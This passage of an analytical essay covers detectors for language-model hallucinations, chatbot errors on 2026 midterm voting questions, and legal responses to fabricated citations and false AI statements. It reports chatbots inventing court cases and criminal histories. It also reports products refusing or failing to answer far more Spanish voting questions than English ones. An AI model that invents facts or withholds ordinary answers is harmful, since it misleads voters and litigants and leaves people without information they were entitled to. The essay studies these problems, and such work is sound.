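| All the same | 0 | 0 |
| Seven and three | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Five and five | 0.69 | 0.30 |
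| All different | 2.30 | 1 |

All answers to a question share one score. If seven answers named G12C and three named G12D, all ten would score 0.27, and a strict threshold would block the right answers along with the wrong ones. The first row is more worrying, because ten identical answers score zero whether they are all right or all wrong.

Grouping by meaning can also go wrong. One model, asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes only 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

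For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. But with two questions per claim, checking a reply with 20 claims would need 120 further answers.

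### How well the measure works

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its AUROC averaged 0.79, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Entropy calculated from the wording alone averaged 0.69, and a method in which the model estimates whether its own answer is true averaged 0.70.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.79 performs well below the checker in the base-rate example. If the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of true claims will catch only about 31% of false ones at that AUROC. To catch 80%, it would have to wrongly flag about 38% of true claims. Under the same assumption, the checker would need an AUROC of about 0.96.

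Later tests show how much the result depends on the questions. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports that with one older model, Falcon 7B, semantic entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.67 on questions drawn from Wikipedia passages to 0.83 on biomedical questions. On its own test, *BEACON* (2026) reports only 0.60 for semantic entropy alone, where 0.50 is chance. A detector that combined semantic entropy with 30 other signals, such as whether the answer survives a change in the question's wording, reached 0.82 in its best run. Using the best run somewhat overstates the combined detector's performance, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason.

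Taking more samples is unlikely to help much. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) varied the number of answers from 3 to 50, using a related method that lets an answer belong partly to several groups. Performance improved quickly up to about ten answers and very little after that. Their models had 1 to 12 billion weights, so the right number for a leading chatbot could differ. Kalai and colleagues' two-sample check on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro is better evidence that disagreement between answers still exposes many errors in stronger models.

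The remaining errors are the ones that a model repeats. Farquhar and colleagues exclude these errors, such as common misconceptions, from their method's scope. One easy extension is to reword the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that a new wording corrects from errors that recur however one asks. It calls the recurring kind "confabulation", which is almost the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by the word. A right answer to a new wording shows that the model had the fact, but no amount of asking will expose an error that recurs in every wording.

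### Looking inside the model

A repeated error might still differ from a fact inside the model. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, 2026) look for the difference in how fragile the answer is. They reason that a model learns a real fact from many varied passages, so many of its weights support the answer. An error memorized from a few odd passages should have much narrower support, even if the model gives it just as confidently.

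Their method takes the answer the model gives and calculates the gradient, the direction in which training would adjust the weights to make that answer more likely. It then adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question and calculates the gradient again. The score is:

- Score = length of the original gradient × (1 − similarity of the two gradients' directions)

A high score means the answer has fragile support. Liew and colleagues report that the score detects errors better than entropy does. They also measured the fragility directly, which took much more computation, and found it was about 2.5 times as high for repeated errors as for facts.

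I doubt this would work as well for imitative falsehoods. A popular myth appears in many varied passages, just as a fact does, so by the same reasoning its support should be broad. The method seems better suited to errors about obscure subjects, which a model may have learned from one bad source.

Unlike sampling and search, probes add almost no delay, because they read activations the model computes anyway. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy without generating the extra answers that sampling requires. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a closed model through a developer interface can't build one.

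Probes also have to work on questions unlike those in their training data. Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a classifier trained on activations. The classifier averaged an AUROC of 0.69 and did worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions. Vaddi and Vaddi's neuron-based detectors did little better than chance outside their own subject. Because a general chatbot receives questions on every subject, a probe's score on familiar questions is a poor predictor of its performance in the product.

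*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison with similar results, ran 16 detectors on 17 sets of tasks, including trivia, summaries, code and the use of software tools, with the same prompts and scoring for all. Detectors with access to a model's internals did best, but access didn't guarantee an improvement. How well a detector worked depended on both the task and the model, and much of the computation often went into gathering evidence, such as extra answers, rather than judging it. GPT-4o mini determined which responses were wrong, so any systematic mistakes it made would distort the comparison. Small differences between detectors are therefore less reliable than the general finding that no detector works equally well across tasks and models.

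### Rules for narrow subjects

Some subjects are narrow enough for people to write the rules down. Take a shop that accepts returns within 30 days if the box is unopened. A programmer can write this as a formal rule:

- Refund allowed = (days since purchase ≤ 30) and (box unopened)

A customer bought headphones 12 days ago, has opened the box and asks for a refund. The chatbot agrees. The checker needs three values from the conversation: 12 days since purchase, box opened, refund promised. The rule returns "not allowed", which contradicts the promise, so the system blocks the reply. Unlike a probe or an entropy score, the system can also show which condition failed.

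The logic always applies its rule correctly if it is given the right values. But those values have to be extracted from ordinary language, usually by a language model, which can make mistakes. If the customer writes that she has "only broken the seal", the model might record the box as unopened, and the false promise would pass the check. The rule may also be out of date or may not cover the question. If the headphones are faulty, a rule about unopened boxes gives the wrong answer every time.

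Rules like this suit prices, deadlines, eligibility and dates. They can't check a biography, because no rule determines where someone studied.

### When the judge has learned the same error

Many checkers use a language model to judge the claims. To test how well this can work, Monperrus read the biographies himself and listed the false statements in them. He then gave five judge models each biography and the list, and asked which of the listed errors appeared in that biography.

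| Judge | Share of flagged errors that were right | Share of errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 34% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 57% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 88% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 92% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 88% | 0.93 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns. Gemini 3 Pro's 0.93 is impressive, but the judge already had the list of errors, so the task was to match statements rather than check whether they were true. Monperrus points out that the method can't detect an error that isn't on the list, and a live product rarely has such a list. The test also covers only one man's life.

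Without the list, Gemini 3 Pro might have done far worse. Its own biography of Monperrus contained four errors, including the wrong year for his doctorate, 2007, and a research post at McGill University that he never held. Qwen3-32B also wrote 2007, so if Gemini had judged Qwen's biography from memory, it could easily have approved the date because it matched its own.

Using a judge model from another company doesn't guarantee independence either. Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b all credited Monperrus with the same European research award, which he never won. Models are trained on much the same text, so a guess that is probable under one model is likely to be probable under another.

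In the base-rate example, the checker missed 10 of 50 false claims. Suppose instead that the judge has learned the same falsehood as the model in 25 of those 50 cases and misses all 25, while still catching 80% of the rest. Now 30 false claims pass instead of 10. Testing the judge on random mistakes wouldn't reveal this, because those are the mistakes it is least likely to share. Having the judge check claims against a reliable document instead of its memory removes much of the problem when such a document is available.

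### Voting questions in the 2026 midterms

Questions about how to vote should be among the easier ones to check, because officials publish the answers, the rules are explicit, and companies know months ahead that people will ask. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report how seven chatbots and AI search tools performed on questions that people commonly type into Google.

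In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact. In 5.9% of the answers, the mistake could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The error rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

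Anthropic and OpenAI had both prepared for such questions. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes an election banner on Claude.ai that directs users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting service. But the banner appears alongside the answer, as Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* notes, so it couldn't lower the share of wrong answers. It might still lower the harm, which the error rate doesn't measure, because a voter who follows the link will find the right deadline.

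Search is the safeguard more likely to affect the answer itself. In April, Anthropic found that two of its models searched the web on 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms when search was available. Those figures don't measure whether the models then answered correctly.

OpenAI went further and gave ChatGPT the data directly. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on October 20 that ChatGPT was now receiving registration deadlines, polling places and other requirements from Democracy Works, the nonprofit behind TurboVote. This might partly explain ChatGPT's lower error rate. But the testers published only six days later, so some of the answers in their sample may predate the change, and ChatGPT could have been more accurate anyway.

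A separate test suggests that supplying good data isn't enough. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), *The Washington Post* had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The chatbots often cited websites that contained wrong information and appeared to be partly AI-written. Writing a complete guide is harder than answering a question about a deadline, so the errors don't show that the voting data failed on the questions it was meant for.

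Formal rules could have caught some of these mistakes. A program could compare every race in a guide with a one-page list of the Senate seats on the ballot. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4. By law, Election Day is the Tuesday after the first Monday in November, so a few lines of code can calculate that the 2026 date was November 3.

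Omissions are harder to catch. In ISD's test, 12% of the answers to general questions in English were wrong or outdated, and another 16% were accurate but left out something a voter would need, such as a deadline or an accepted form of identification. A check that verifies each claim separately would pass all of these incomplete answers, because every claim in them is true. Catching omissions takes a different kind of rule, such as requiring any answer about registering to include the state's deadline.

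A stricter product might also leave more voters without an answer. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner also asked some of the questions in Spanish. The products gave a refusal, an error message or no answer to 32% of the Spanish voting questions, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Guardrails may not be the cause, since these figures include technical faults. But the error rate doesn't count refusals, and someone who can't find out when registration closes may still miss the deadline.

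## What laws, court rules and company policies change

Laws and court rules affect a model's errors only through the people and companies they bind, who may retrain the model, add a check or read its answers more carefully. To judge such a rule, we need to know whom it binds, what they have to do, and whether errors fell afterward. Courts are a good place to start because people count the errors there.

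### The duty to check a citation

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the answer was yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already applies to false citations in court filings. Anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The rule binds lawyers and people who represent themselves, but not the companies that make chatbots, so it can keep false citations out of court without making any model more accurate.

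Some courts and individual judges have added their own rules. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* describes a Pennsylvania judge's order requiring lawyers and self-represented litigants to disclose any use of generative AI and certify their citations.

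National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that AI disclosure orders add little, because a lawyer who files unchecked citations is already breaking Rule 11. It proposes that everyone attach a copy of each case they cite, so that the court's filing system can reject any citation without a matching case. This would stop most invented cases, because there would be no decision to download, but a lawyer could still attach a real decision and misdescribe it.

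### Heavier penalties

Sanctions in Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a legal technology vendor's list of 19 US cases, range from $2,000 to $110,204. The highest was in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case in which three briefs cited 15 nonexistent decisions and attributed invented quotations to eight real authorities. The court charged $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fake quotation, which came to $15,500. The rest was the other side's legal fees. In June 2026, a federal court in Mississippi fined four lawyers from both sides of one lawsuit and barred two of them from appearing in the district for two years.

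*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that courts have raised penalties because lighter ones did not deter people. Even a sanctioned lawyer may make another error. A federal court in Colorado fined one lawyer and his firm $3,000 in 2025, then fined them another $5,000 in 2026 after a later brief in the same case misdescribed a decision.

A fine is also unlikely to deter someone who doesn't know that chatbots invent court cases. According to UNC Law Library, self-represented litigants account for about 60% of the recorded US cases. They often don't know that chatbots do this, and don't have access to the commercial databases that would expose a fake.

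Lawyers who know that a model can make errors may still leave the checking to another model. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California lawyer used ChatGPT to "enhance" his drafts, then ran them through other AI platforms to look for errors. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested six language models on a related task. The models read passages from court opinions and picked the holding, or legal conclusion, for which the court had cited a case. Demir had removed the right holding from 1,670 of the questions, so the correct choice was "none of these", but the models still picked a holding in 38–86% of them. Most of the models were cheap and did little or no reasoning. Stronger ones might do better, but a lawyer who uses a quick chatbot check should expect it to approve some bad citations.

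### What the case counts measure

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the main database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It listed 129 cases in late May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and about twelve times as many, 1,598, on June 9, 2026, according to American Legal Blogger. Both totals are worldwide, although people sometimes cite the later one as a US figure. AFP's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) counted 1,116 US cases among about 1,600 in mid-June.

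With few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The database therefore leaves out every fake that nobody noticed. Its total depends on three quantities:

- Recorded cases = filings written with AI × share containing hallucinated material × share of those that a court detects and discusses

Suppose people write 10,000 filings with AI in one year, 2% contain a fake, and courts discuss 5% of the fakes. The database gains 10 cases. The next year people write 50,000 such filings, only 1% contain a fake, and courts discuss 20% of them. The database gains 100 cases, although the error rate has halved.

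Both use and detection grew. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase is far too small to explain a twelvefold rise, but the survey leaves out self-represented litigants and doesn't measure how much of each filing people wrote with AI. Detection probably matters more. Charlotin started the database only in April 2025, so part of the early growth came from finding older cases. Since then, readers have sent him new ones, and judges have learned to look for fakes.

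The rising count therefore doesn't show that sanctions failed or that courts punished a larger share of the cases. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, saw a continuing crackdown in these US figures from the database, but the percentages calculated from the same figures suggest the opposite.

| | 2025 | 2026, to July 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded US cases | 524 | 668 |
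| Self-represented litigants responsible | 308 (59%) | 405 (61%) |
| Cases with a monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| Cases with a disciplinary referral | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

The share of cases with a fine fell by half. Self-represented litigants made up about the same share of cases in both years, so a change in who was responsible can't explain the drop. Many of the 2026 cases may still have been awaiting a decision on sanctions, which would make the drop look larger than it was.

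### Why the count began to fall

The number of cases began to fall in 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. At that pace, the fourth-quarter total would be about 200.

Some of this decline will probably disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The November total of 2,334 minus the four quarterly figures leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at 712 in late December 2025, so about 230 of the older cases must have been added later. Similar additions could raise the recent quarters considerably, though they would have to nearly double the fourth-quarter count to bring it level with the third.

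Charlotin gives most of the credit to better models and tools, which would leave little for court rules. But Demir cites a study that found no consistent decline in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models, ending with GPT-5.1. This finding weakens his explanation for 2025 but not necessarily for 2026, because much stronger models have come out since GPT-5.1.

Errors may also have become harder to notice. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir found in the database in October, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support. Opposing counsel has to read the case to catch this kind of error. If models now invent fewer cases but misdescribe more real ones, the number of recorded matters could fall faster than the actual number of errors.

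### When a company pays for a false answer

Court rules on citations bind the person who files the document. Liability law can instead reach the company whose product gave the false answer.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the real policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this, found negligent misrepresentation, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The exchange took place in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot may well not have used a large language model, but the tribunal's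 reasoning would apply equally to one that did.

On May 28, 2026, a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against false claims in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. For some searches that included the word "scam", the overviews described a publishing house and its subsidiary as "known for dubious business practices", according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. The system had confused the two with other companies. German courts had previously shielded search engines from direct liability for the pages they list, but the Munich court held that an overview is Google's own content, as The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) explains. The court also rejected Google's argument that people can check the sources themselves. The ruling was not final, and *Google pushes back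 against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google would appeal.

A US court gave more weight to warnings to users. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon worked out that this was untrue and didn't publish it. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because its disclaimers meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact.

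A company protected by a disclaimer can meet the legal standard without making its model more accurate, while a company without that protection has a reason to prevent errors, at least those that harm someone who might sue. But neither the Munich court nor the Canadian tribunal ordered anyone to reach a particular level of accuracy. Google could comply with the injunction by showing no overview for searches about the two publishers, and Air Canada could comply by paying. An invented software release date harms nobody in particular, so it would probably never reach a court.

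### Accuracy under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers false statements about living people even if they do no financial harm. It binds any organization that decides how and why to process personal data. Article 5 requires the organization to keep the data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 lets people demand a correction.

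These duties suit a customer database, where a clerk can find a wrong birthday and replace it. A language model has no such entry, because it generates the date from its weights each time someone asks, and the date may change from one answer to the next.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested the law on this point. Its first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about him. Blocking true statements along with false ones is the usual drawback of a guardrail.

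noyb's second complaint, in March 2025, concerned a far more serious error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT about himself, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story included true details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had begun to search the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story, but noyb objected that the false data might still be in the model.

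This error did disappear from ChatGPT's answers, but that isn't evidence that the complaint worked, because a general change to the product, the addition of search, came before the complaint. The threat of such complaints may have encouraged OpenAI to add search, but search also had obvious commercial value.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and keep it throughout their use, whether or not anyone complains. Developers must also state that level, and how they measured it, in the system's instructions.

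The Act sets no percentage for accuracy. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose, and a system could make many errors and still comply if its developer had good grounds for the level it declared. The declaration might be more useful than the requirement that accuracy be appropriate, because buyers could compare products and check the declared figure against their own results.

Article 15 doesn't cover most chatbot answers because it applies only to high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring, education and helping judges research the law. The part of the list about judges doesn't cover research tools sold only to lawyers, although lawyers filed many of the fake citations. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models cover matters such as documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, systemic risk, but they set no standard of factual accuracy.

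Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The EU has postponed this to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Companies may prepare early, but nobody can yet measure how compliance affects error rates.

### A written rule and a trained model

Companies also write rules for their own models. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks the possible outcomes when a model is uncertain:

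1. A confident right answer
2. A hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

This order is sensible, but it doesn't determine when a model should guess, because it is consistent with a penalty of any size for wrong answers. If the penalty is 0.01 points, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above about 1%. If it is 99 points, the chance must be above 99%. A model that almost always guesses and one that almost never does could both follow the ranking, depending on the penalty.

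The document also has no effect on a model until OpenAI turns it into training examples, rewards or instructions. The ranking was already in the first version, from May 2024, which came before o1, o3, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6.1 Terra. It therefore can't explain why o3 guessed much more often than o1, or why GPT-6.1 Terra guessed much less often than GPT-5.6 Terra. Penalizing wrong answers would bring the tests closer to the ranking, but a company would still have to train its models for them.

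Policies for staff have the same weakness. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a law firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer who chaired its AI subcommittee still filed quotations that didn't exist. When someone pointed this out, he deleted only the quotation marks, so his correction still misdescribed the decisions. He had to pay $2,500 himself, but the firm was not sanctioned.

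### How to find out whether a rule works

Nobody appears to have shown that any of these rules lowered an error rate. The court databases can't show it because they contain only the errors that someone caught. Lee (2026) likewise warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that the British figures don't establish how often different groups make errors.

A better study would start with all filings, or a random sample, and check every citation. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) did something similar for science. It audited 111 million references and estimated that 0.11–0.24% were hallucinated across a broad middle range of journals. The audit includes correct references, so its rates don't rise merely because people publish more papers or editors catch more fakes.

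Federal courts offer a natural experiment for testing whether judges' orders on AI affect the number of false citations. The courts generally assign cases to judges at random, and some judges have issued such orders while colleagues in the same courthouse have not. Researchers could compare the share of false citations in filings before the two groups of judges. Better models would affect both groups equally, so a persistent difference would be good evidence that the orders have an effect.

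If one citation in 500 is false and a court order halves that rate, a study would need roughly 23,500 citations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more in practice, because false citations tend to cluster in a few filings. Software could check whether each case exists, but people would still have to read a sample to see whether the real cases support the claims. The researchers should also record how many filers used AI, since an order might reduce errors by discouraging AI use rather than by making people check their citations.

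OpenAI could test its ranking more directly by training two copies of a model on the same data, adding examples and rewards based on the ranking for only one, and publishing how many right answers, wrong answers and abstentions each gives.
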